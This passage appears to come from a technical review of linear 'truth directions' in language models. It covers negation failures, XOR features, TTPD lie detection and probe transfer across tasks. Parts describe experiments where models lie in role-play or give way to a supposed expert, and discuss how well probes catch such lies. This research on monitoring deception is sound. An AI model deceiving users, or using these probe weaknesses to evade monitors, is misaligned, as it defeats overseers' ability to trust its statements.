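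In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise followed by a related hypothesis, and moved the premise's activation along a truth direction. The hypothesis's position shifted along the same direction, as expected if the model uses the premise's truth to assess what comes next. They concluded that such directions are among the causal links in this inference. But the probes' outputs also often changed with surrounding sentences that had no bearing on the hypothesis's truth, so the directions don't represent truth alone.

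A successful push also doesn't show how the model reaches the new verdict. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes interventions that flip a decision through later computation that doesn't occur when the model reaches the same decision naturally. We can't directly observe whether this has happened in a real model, but the pushes in these experiments are large enough that it could have. An NIE near 1 establishes that the mass-mean direction can control the verdict, and makes it likely, but not certain, that the model ordinarily relies on it.

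## Why a truth direction can fail on negated statements

Probes trained only on sentences without "not" labelled many negated sentences backwards. Marks and Tegmark suspected a second feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones, but they did not isolate it. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, of Heidelberg University and the Weizmann Institute of Science, used the same data to estimate both a general truth direction and one that reverses for negated sentences.

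### Two directions instead of one

Their model gives each statement two labels. The truth label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Paris is in Spain. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Spain. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
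| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product τp is +1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" taken out. Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation for a statement as

â = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation of the statement's dataset, with separate averages for the affirmative and negated versions of each topic. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both versions, while t_P points from false to true among affirmative statements and from true to false among negated ones. The algebra is the same as in the earlier illustration with a truth vector T and an association vector A, but t_P need not represent association.

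To find the two vectors, the researchers use ordinary least squares, which makes the sum of |a − â|² over all statements as small as possible, where a is the measured activation. Suppose the data contain equally many affirmative and negated statements, and half of each are true. Setting the derivatives to zero then makes t_G the average of τ(a − μ) and t_P the average of τp(a − μ). If θ_A is the mean difference between true and false affirmative statements, and θ_N the same for negated ones, this gives

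t_G = (θ_A + θ_N) / 4 and t_P = (θ_A − θ_N) / 4

So with balanced data, t_G points the same way as the mass-mean direction computed from affirmative and negated statements together, but is shorter. For example, if θ_A = (2, 4) and θ_N = (2, −4), then t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2).

The failure on negated statements follows directly. Solving the two equations for the mean differences gives θ_A = 2(t_G + t_P) and θ_N = 2(t_G − t_P), so a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements scores activations along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones is

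2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe transfers if t_G is longer than t_P. If they are equally long, the gap vanishes and the probe drops to chance, and if t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. In the example, a true negated statement lies at (1, −2) relative to its dataset's average and a false one at (−1, 2). The affirmative probe, which points along (1, 2), scores them −3 and +3, while t_G scores them +1 and −1.

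If t_G and t_P are at right angles, as in the earlier illustration, the cosine of the angle between the two mean differences is (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²). If they aren't at right angles, the numerator stays the same because its cross terms cancel, but the denominator is smaller. The cosine therefore keeps its sign and moves further from zero.

### What the fit finds

Bürger and colleagues used six topics: cities, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, classes of animals, inventors' home countries and scientific facts. The affirmative sets range from 164 to 1,496 statements and come from Marks and Tegmark or from Azaria and Mitchell. For each topic they also had statements that were negated, joined with "and" or "or", or translated into German. Bürger, a native German speaker, checked the translations.

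Most of their figures are for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, at layer 12 and the last token of each statement. They chose this layer because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to the variation within each group. They also found a two-dimensional pattern in the base version of that model, LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-27B, each at a layer chosen the same way.

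t_G separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, for affirmative and negated statements alike. The researchers also fitted the vectors on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The AUROC for t_G stayed close to 1 for both polarities, while the AUROC for t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. So t_P carries a strong signal about something other than truth.

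To see whether two directions are enough, they subtracted each dataset's mean activation, then averaged the activations for its true and false statements separately. This removes variation unrelated to truth. The first two principal components of the resulting averages accounted for more than 60% of the variance and closely matched t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. In the raw activations, the same two components account for only about 10% of the variance. Adding German statements and statements containing "and" or "or" produced no prominent third component.

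After Bürger and colleagues deleted both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics, presumably because each topic has its own cues. When they added "and" sentences to the training data, the new probe also worked on "and" and "or" sentences about other topics, so these sentences share some structure beyond the two directions. They therefore claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

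True and false number comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P, as if the model represented "larger than" and "smaller than" as neither affirmative nor negated. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth axes for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements point in opposite directions. Llama-3-8B is smaller but apparently doesn't have these opposite truth axes, which suggests that capability matters more than size, although the two experiments also differ in layer and fine-tuning.

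### From a direction to a lie detector

A direction only ranks statements, and a classifier also needs a cut-off. Marks and Tegmark had avoided the problem by subtracting each test set's own average. Bürger and colleagues instead built a classifier that can judge a single statement, which they call Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD). It works as follows:

1. Fit t_G to affirmative and negated statements.
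2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative from negated statements, which yields a polarity direction. (This is not t_P, which can't tell the two apart.)
3. Reduce each activation to two numbers, its positions along t_G and along the polarity direction.
4. Train a logistic regression on these two numbers to predict truth.

The method includes a polarity direction because negated statements need a slightly different cut-off. The researchers compared it with logistic regression, contrast-consistent search and the mass-mean probe, to which they added a learned cut-off for fairness. The table gives accuracies in per cent for Llama-3-8B, with standard deviations over repeated training runs.

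| Method | Statements on an unseen topic | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
| Mass-mean | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

On unseen topics, the more elaborate method beats the mass-mean probe by only 1.7 points. This lead should come mainly from the polarity-dependent cut-off, since t_G is nearly the same as the mass-mean direction of the balanced data. Most of the improvement over the older probes seems to come from including negated statements in the training data.

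Contrast-consistent search should in principle find t_G when researchers pair a statement with its negation, because τ changes sign within such a pair and τp does not, but its results vary widely from run to run. Schouten and Bloem (2025) found in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the method is unreliable on datasets whose pairs differ in more than one way. They rewrote it as an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved exactly without a random starting point. With this version they recovered the shared truth and polarity subspace in Llama-2-7B, and one of their directions follows the truth of the statement without its "not", as τp does.

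#### How much the 94% covers

The claim of 94% accuracy in detecting lies comes from the role-play replies. The researchers used 26 scenarios, each with two versions, only one of which gives the model a reason to lie. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who must sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about insects. The model gave four replies to each version, and Bürger sorted all 208 by hand. The 94% figure covers only the 49 unambiguous lies and 55 unambiguous truthful replies. Another 63 replies fitted neither category. The remaining 41 were ambiguous, and TTPD identified only 59% of the ambiguous lies. Including all 41 would lower its accuracy to about 88%.

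TTPD's lead over the mass-mean probe amounts to three or four of the 104 replies. Its lead over logistic regression is larger and comes mostly from the lies, of which TTPD detected 91% and logistic regression 57%.

A classifier might also detect the incentive to lie instead of the lie. To check this, Bürger and colleagues looked at replies in which the model was honest despite an incentive to lie. TTPD correctly classified 82% of them as truthful and the mass-mean probe 100%, which counts against this explanation, but there were only six such replies. The prompts state the relevant facts, such as the termites, so a detector could succeed here by comparing the reply with the prompt. It might then miss a falsehood about something the prompt doesn't mention.

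TTPD's weak point was still its cut-off between true and false. In the cities set, t_G ranked every true statement above every false one, but TTPD misclassified about 200 of the 1,496 statements, nearly all of them false statements it labelled as true. For the role-play replies, the ranking was almost perfect, but there were about eight errors, most of them undetected lies.

### The balance changes from layer to layer

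Bürger and colleagues examined one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Angelos Poulis, Mark Crovella and Evimaria Terzi of Boston University repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the share of truth-related variance each direction explains changes across layers. At layer 7, t_P explains 0.38 of it and t_G explains 0.10. By layer 12, each explains about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explains more than t_P, whose share is falling.

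These shares allow a rough test of the formula. If the two vectors are at right angles and the data are balanced, the variance each explains is proportional to its squared length, so the cosine between the affirmative and negated axes is the difference of the shares divided by their sum:

- At layer 7, (0.10 − 0.38) / 0.48 ≈ −0.58, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should rank negated ones backwards.
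- At layer 12, the cosine is 0, so the probe should be near chance.
- From layer 16 on, the cosine is positive, so the probe should transfer.

Poulis and colleagues measured this transfer separately, training a probe on affirmative sentences about cities and testing it on their negations. Its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but it transferred well in the middle layers. Both the reversal and the recovery occur in the layers the formula predicts. A cosine of −0.58 can produce an AUROC near 0 even though it is far from −1. If the probe separates true from false affirmative statements by six standard deviations, it separates negated ones by about three and a half in the wrong direction, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.01.

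The agreement depends on several assumptions. The calculation treats the probe as a mean difference, but Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, which can give a different direction. It also assumes that the activations vary equally along both axes. It ignores everything outside the two directions, which accounts for roughly 52% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and 34% at layer 12. Some of that variance may be specific to cities, and a probe trained and tested on cities could use it.

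Vicidomini (2026), an independent researcher, measured the cosine directly in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in the preprint *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. At layer 14 of 28 it was −0.415. The affirmative direction reached an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. If the distributions were bell curves of equal width and the mean differences were equally long, a cosine of −0.415 would predict an AUROC of about 0.19 for the affirmative direction on negated statements. This prediction is correctly below chance, but the measured value is lower still. A longer mean difference among the negated statements would explain the gap, and can occur if t_G and t_P are not at right angles.

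#### A stage of processing

Because t_P fades, Poulis and colleagues doubt that the two-dimensional pattern is a universal property of truth directions. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 for Llama-3-8B, and the two directions happen to be equally strong at that layer in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the rotation of the city axes that Marks and Tegmark had seen. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes from early layers point in different directions, while those from late layers point in similar ones, so the truth direction seems to become more stable in later layers.

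From layer 4 onward, the early probes separate true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly, so the model must already have some information about whether Paris belongs with France. None of these statements contains "not", so describing the probes as capturing mainly sentence polarity can't be quite right if it means that they detect only that word. In the early layers, "not" doesn't seem to affect the information about Paris and France.

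The pattern can be real even if it is only a stage in the model's processing. A model that looks up a fact and then applies the negation will hold both results for some layers, and several model families may do this at different depths. A probe may therefore work better on a later layer than on the one where true and false statements are furthest apart. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the direction that reverses under negation still dominated halfway through the network, so choosing the right layer requires a test on negated statements.

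### Truth as an exclusive or

A neural network needs a nonlinear step to apply "not". A statement is true if either the claim without its "not" is true (a) or the statement contains "not" (b), but not both. This is an exclusive or (XOR), written a ⊕ b, and no weighted sum of a and b with a cut-off can compute it. If the four combinations of a and b are drawn as the corners of a square, the two corners where a ⊕ b is true are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Because the model needs this nonlinear step, it makes sense that t_G would become prominent later than t_P.

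Interventions in a related task offer some causal evidence that models combine features like these. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) studied how two models decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One part of the activations encodes whether the two sentences describe the same event, and another encodes whether they have the same polarity. Changing both parts together produced the predicted answer more reliably than changing either alone.

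The product τp is +1 exactly when either the statement is true or it contains "not", but not both, so t_P is the direction for an XOR of truth and negation. This connects the failure on negated statements to a broader worry that Marks raised in January 2024 in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*.

#### Why other XORs would threaten transfer

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that models often represent the XOR of two features even when they have no obvious use for it. Marks thought this absurd and set out to disprove it. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements about cities and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B to detect "starts with Alice" ⊕ "contains not", which the model should have no reason to compute. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, as they were for every other XOR he tried.

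As a control, he shuffled the model's weights, which removes what it learned in training. The probe's accuracy on the XOR then didn't exceed 75%. A probe can reach that level by detecting whether at least one of "Alice" and "not" is present, which matches the XOR in three of the four combinations. So these features result in some way from training, not from the architecture alone.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth, a, on data in which some other feature, b, is always absent. Then a and a ⊕ b are identical throughout the training data, and the probe has no reason to prefer one to the other. If v_a and v_⊕ are their directions, at right angles to each other, the probe learns v_a + v_⊕. In new data where b is always present, a ⊕ b is the opposite of a, and the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false statements is proportional to

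|v_a|² − |v_⊕|²

This is the same formula as for negation. If the two directions are equally long, accuracy falls to 50%. But b can be any feature that the model represents and that is constant in the training data, such as the topic, the speaker or the language. Researchers can add negated sentences to a training set, but they can't vary every feature of a language model, and even a thousand features form 499,500 pairs.

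#### Why probes transfer anyway

In practice, probes often transfer. In the same experiment, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, though one trained on affirmative statements worked much less well on negated ones. Transfer likely often works because most XOR directions are short. In Marks's plots, "contains not" appears along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR only becomes visible from about the sixth. If v_⊕ is half as long as v_a, the gap in scores shrinks to 60% of its size in training, which may reduce accuracy only slightly.

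Shah replied that he would expect this difference. A model would handle negation by combining "not" with other features, so it may represent that XOR strongly. Other XORs would arise as by-products of useful computation and be represented only weakly. Marks accepted that a rule such as "always combine with not" was plausible, but he still found it strange that a model would represent the XOR of "contains true" and "contains banana".

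The effect may also be less general than his results suggest. Another researcher tried a similar experiment with a different model, putting Alice or Bob in front of Amazon reviews, and reached at most 75% accuracy on the XOR. A reader of the post also sketched a proof that a model can't represent every possible XOR of many features at once. Representing all the XORs of n features, including XORs of three or more, requires an activation with roughly 2^(n/2) entries. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 entries, enough for about 24 features, which is far fewer than a language model needs.

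Nobody in the discussion established where the faint XORs come from. Marks thought the most likely explanation was that many useful features each correlate slightly with "a and b", so a probe can add them up. A reader suggested instead that the model computes feature a slightly differently when b is present, which would let a probe detect the XOR. Under either explanation, a probe trained on narrow data could still be applied to data containing a feature whose XOR with truth is large, as it is for negation in the early layers. High accuracy on the training distribution would not reveal the problem, because a and a ⊕ b can be told apart only in data where b varies.

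## Whether one truth direction serves all kinds of task

A probe can come to depend on any feature that stays the same throughout its training data, such as the kind of task. Most experiments so far have used short statements containing one or two facts. Researchers disagree about whether a single direction also separates true from false when models answer exam questions, do sums, summarise articles and hold conversations. Some studies that seem to contradict each other measured different things.

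### Statement truth and answer correctness

Marks and Tegmark studied the truth of statements, whereas the Harvard group trained its probes to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The two tasks may seem interchangeable, since one can rewrite a question and its answer as a statement.

A direction for statement truth could be perfectly general and still do poorly at catching a model's own mistakes. A model may well contain the information that a wrong answer supplied by researchers is wrong, but when it produces a wrong answer itself, it often lacks the right one. Suppose a model learned in training that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It will answer "Sydney", and a probe that perfectly read off what the model represents as true would label that answer true. To label it incorrect, a probe would have to pick up something else, such as signs that the model was unsure.

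### From simple statements to questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements and tested them on material increasingly unlike those statements. They used four kinds of probe, including the mass-mean probe and a small nonlinear network, and the same six topics as Bürger and colleagues.

Bao and colleagues first tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements transfer to negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The choice of probe made little difference in the stronger models, so they attribute the earlier failures to the models rather than the probes. But their threshold for success requires only that a probe do better than chance.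 They also read each model at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, which is near the point where transfer to negated statements starts to succeed, so some of the apparent effect of model size could come from the choice of layer.

The remaining tests used Llama-3.1-8B and probes trained on affirmative and negated statements together. These probes did better than chance on sentences joined with "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three topics. They also worked on questions from MMLU and TriviaQA. The MMLU test used 50 questions from each of 57 subjects, with one right and one wrong option per question. For TriviaQA, the model wrote 20 answers to each question. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt generally helped, and making three of the five examples wrong made little difference on MMLU.

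The probes trained on statements even ranked the MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This may be because Llama lacks the information to answer many of the questions, which would make the MMLU labels a poor guide to what it represents as true. If so, simple statements with clear labels may be better training data than examples from the task itself.

On TriviaQA, 55% of the model's answers were correct. The best probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, so it kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. This fits the Sydney example, since many of the wrong answers may have been the best the model had.

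### More steps to the verdict

These tests changed the subject and the format, but most of the statements still took only one or two facts to check. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. One series, about the locations of cities, runs from simple statements to sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." and then to lists of five or six cities. The other consists of equations with one, two or three operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. The false equations are off by 1 to 10. The main results come from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

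Probes performed nearly as well when the subject changed. At layer 25, a probe trained only on equations with one operation ranked true statements about cities above false ones with an average AUROC of 0.96. Because arithmetic and geography have so little in common, this is rather good evidence that the probe detects something common to both kinds of statement.

Adding steps to the task hurt performance much more. Probes trained on simple city statements transferred to negated and "and" sentences, but their performance dropped sharply when the sentence required counting over five cities. Training on the harder task of counting over two cities didn't solve the problem. That probe scored 0.57 on five-city counting, whereas one trained on five-city counting scored 0.82. A linear probe could therefore find the information, but the direction learned from two-city counting captured little of it.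 Performance didn't drop in the same way on two-city sentences, and Poulis and colleagues think this is because the model can check them by comparing two facts, without counting. Even when probes were trained and tested on lists of the same length, performance started to fall at three cities.

With arithmetic, a probe trained on one operation did much worse on two and worse still on three. A probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. This is weaker evidence against a general direction, because the model may not have computed whether the equation is correct by the full stop, which would leave the probe nothing to detect. The researchers did not compare the probes with the model's own answers to the same problems, which would help show whether the model or the probe was failing. Sentences with more operations are also longer, so length may contribute to the drop.

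Rewording statements can also make truth probes less reliable. Haller and colleagues (2025) corrupted the input statements instead of making them harder and, according to Poulis and colleagues, also found the probes more fragile than researchers had assumed.

### A question in front, or small talk afterwards

The truth direction also depends on the text around a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements inside a prompt that asks whether they are correct and ends in "Answer:". For the simple city statements, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. Probes trained on bare statements also lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was present. Replacing the final colon with a full stop gave similar results, so the colon was not the cause. Different wordings of the question, however, gave closely aligned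 directions.

Including a question in the prompt also made some probes generalize better. With any of the questions, the probe trained on one-operation equations reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the simple city statements, and the probe trained on two-operation equations reached 0.96. The question may lead the model to represent its verdict in the same form for all these tasks. But a probe that reads the end of the prompt could also be detecting that the model is about to write "Yes", which matches the statement's truth only if the model answers correctly. In their patching experiment, Marks and Tegmark had found that activations at the end of the prompt affect the answer separately from those at the end of the statement.

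A similar problem arises in conversations. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into short dialogues in which an assistant says something true or false. They wrote the dialogues themselves, so the "lies" are just falsehoods attributed to the assistant. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and always left the test topic out of the training data.

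Probes trained on the bare statements worked well on dialogues that ended with the true or false sentence, but very poorly when a little small talk followed it. Probes trained on short dialogues had the same problem with longer ones. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens then ended every dialogue with a fixed phrase asking the model whether the conversation contained a lie. This greatly improved transfer from short to long dialogues but slightly reduced accuracy on the short ones. A control phrase about counting letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from ending every text the same way.

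The probe may have failed because it read only the last token. If the model stores information about whether a sentence is true at the end of that sentence, as the patching results suggest, it probably doesn't copy that information to the end of any small talk that follows. The direction might work well at the earlier token. Anyone monitoring conversations could test this by applying the probe at the end of every sentence.

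### Training on forty datasets

If a narrow training set lets a probe pick up incidental features, a natural remedy is to vary the training data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task. They trained probes on up to 41 datasets from 14 of the types and tested them on eight datasets from the other three: short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. Most of the material consists of correct and incorrect answers to a prompt. The incorrect answers came from multiple-choice options or from other models such as GPT-4, so the study tests whether probes can distinguish correct from incorrect answers when the answers are supplied.

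The researchers first tested training on a single dataset, TruthfulQA, the source of the Harvard group's directions. On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a logistic-regression probe trained on it was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples but only 54% accurate on average on the eight other datasets. The mass-mean probe's accuracies were 77% and 51%, where 50% is chance. The direction hardly transfers as a classifier, but it isn't useless elsewhere, since the earlier experiments with ITI had improved accuracy on other benchmarks by a few points.

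Varied training data improved this considerably. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the eight test datasets, first when the training data excluded the whole type of task, then when it included the test dataset's own training examples. "Asking the model" means prompting it to say whether the answer is correct, with examples from the corresponding training data.

| Method (LLaMA-2-7B-chat) | Task type absent | Own examples included |
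|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 64.8 | 68.7 |
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Logistic regression | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7 | 85.2 |

Variety in the training data mattered far more than quantity, as ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. When the training data didn't include the type of task being tested, the mass-mean probe reached 73.9% accuracy on LLaMA-2-13B-chat, only about one point better than asking the model, and 77.1% on Mistral-7B.

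Liu and colleagues take these results as support for a universal "truthfulness hyperplane", the boundary at right angles to a general truth direction. The mass-mean results fit that well, since adding examples of the test task improved accuracy by only about one point. Logistic regression gained ten points, which suggests that each task also has its own signal, which a trained probe can use.

The claim is less clear-cut because the probes read the outputs of many attention heads joined into one long vector. The researchers chose the heads by how well each one did on each training dataset. A single hyperplane in that vector may combine separate signals from different heads. The transfer to new types of task shows that tasks share some of the information, but it needn't lie along one direction in any one place in the model.

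### Correctness of a model's own answers

A year later, a group at Apple reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B write their own answers to questions from seven tasks, and another language model marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The tasks were general factual questions (Natural Questions and SimpleQA), questions on general topics with a passage of text (TriviaQA and SQuAD), biology questions (BioASQ), and mathematical word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K).

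Probes transferred between some of the factual tasks, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but mostly failed to transfer between these and biology or mathematics. The cosine between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Azizian and colleagues call directions with a cosine below 0.5 near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better. The correlation was 0.59, so the cosine accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

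They then trained probes that could use only a few entries of the activation vector. For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the selected entries overlapped. This low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because when several entries carry much the same information, training may select any one of them.

Even probes trained on six tasks together did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. The researchers also used labelled examples from the seventh task to find the best weighted combination of the other six tasks' directions. This still fell short, so part of the signal for the seventh task must lie outside the space that those six directions span. A more elaborate system that switched between 16 nonlinear probes did no better.

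A more cautious cut-off let fewer wrong answers pass as correct, but it also rejected more correct ones. Azizian and colleagues aimed to let through at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. Ordinary probes let through 34% on average, and far more on some tasks. The most cautious method let through 9%, but it recognised only 24% of the correct answers.

#### A small study with supplied answers

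*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Houston, has since reported similar results using supplied answers. The study tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It was small, with just 50 questions to find the direction for each task. For each question, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences.

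They compared truth directions from three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA. No two of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31 in any model, and in Llama-3.1-8B none exceeded 0.10. The table shows how much the ARC-Challenge direction improved accuracy, in percentage points, over choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

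| Test task | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent factual correctness and what they call calibrated truthfulness in separate subspaces. TruthfulQA looks unusual, as it did when Liu and colleagues trained on it alone. But many of its true answers are worded more cautiously than its false ones, so the direction derived from it may work partly because of style. The HellaSwag results are weaker evidence about transfer, since even the direction derived from HellaSwag made two of the three models worse.

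The first column also shows that a low cosine doesn't rule out good transfer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the cosine between the ARC and MMLU directions was below 0.16, yet the ARC direction improved MMLU biology by 20 points, while MMLU's own direction didn't improve it. Either 50 questions are too few to find a direction accurately, or the cosine is the wrong way to compare directions.

### A spectrum from general to specific

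*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a 2026 preprint by Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues at Columbia University and elsewhere, tries to reconcile the two positions. It proposes that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in several domains, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain will pick up a mixture of these, so its failure in another domain doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

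Their main model was the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, and they built datasets for five types of truth.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information", with a verdict on whether this was wrong |

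Two more datasets concern honesty. For sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its own answer for the expert's, they counted the new answer as a lie. For the other dataset, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers labelled true ones as lies.

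Probes trained on any one of the five types of truth worked well on the other four. On the two lying datasets they did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, including these two, and roughly matched the best probe for each domain.

However, the joint probe has to score false statements above true ones with the dishonest prompt and true statements above false ones with ordinary prompts, so it can't be detecting statement truth alone. A single linear probe can do both only if the activations also contain something like an exclusive or of whether the statement is true and whether the prompt is dishonest. "Saying what the situation calls for" might describe such a direction better than "truth".

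Probes trained on the types of truth other than ethics also detected sycophantic lies better in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model (AUROC 0.74) than in the chat version (0.62). Ying and colleagues suggest that this drop might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the experiment shows only that the drop and the increase in sycophancy accompany the same training.

#### A better way to compare two directions

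The ordinary cosine treats every entry of the activation vector alike, even though most of the variation occurs along a few directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model the vectors have 8,192 entries, but the data effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions. Two probes may point in quite different directions in the remaining thousands without this affecting a single classification. Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine:

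cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, true and false together. For example, take activations with two uncorrelated entries whose variances are 100 and 1, and probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposed. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because both probes depend mostly on the first entry, which they weight equally.

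Transfer was almost perfectly linear in this measure, which accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, although the ordinary cosine between the two directions was near zero.

The Mahalanobis cosine tracks transfer so closely because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Its numerator is the covariance of those scores, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The test domain's own probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores closely follow it must also rank the statements well. Computing the measure requires activations and labels from the test domain, so it can explain transfer afterwards but can't forecast how a probe will do on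 a new task. The result mainly matters for interpreting the earlier studies, because it shows that low ordinary cosines are poor evidence that tasks have separate truth directions. The failures of transfer that Azizian and colleagues measured don't depend on the cosine.

#### Erasing the general directions

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues removed them in stages:

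1. Train a probe on all the domains, delete its direction from the activations, and train another on what is left. They did this five times.
2. Delete nine more directions in the same way, three shared by all the types of truth except ethics and six shared by definitions, empirical facts and fiction.
3. Train probes on each domain separately.

The first general direction was at least 85% accurate in every domain, and the next four also did well. The probes from the last step were still accurate in their own domain but near chance in the others. In a second experiment, the researchers used LEACE, EleutherAI's concept-erasure method, to remove everything a linear probe could use to classify one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked in their own domains and transferred to some of the remaining domains but not others, as one would expect if some directions are shared by several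 domains but not all.

Language models wrote much of the data, so some of the domain-specific directions may reflect patterns in how Gemini 3 Pro turned true claims into false ones. Those directions would then be specific to the dataset rather than to a type of truth.

#### Which directions steer better

The steering test that favoured the specific directions over the general one used 1,024 short factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, such as two people's names. Steering along a specific direction raised the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.05. Steering along the general direction lowered the log by 0.07, which multiplies the ratio by about 0.93. Both effects are tiny.

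Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for why the general direction does badly. It may be only a combination of specific directions, with no role of its own in producing answers. Or the problem may be that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the questions test only facts. The second explanation has some support, because the sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. If that explanation is right, a direction shared by several factual domains might steer better.

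### Two verdicts on joint training

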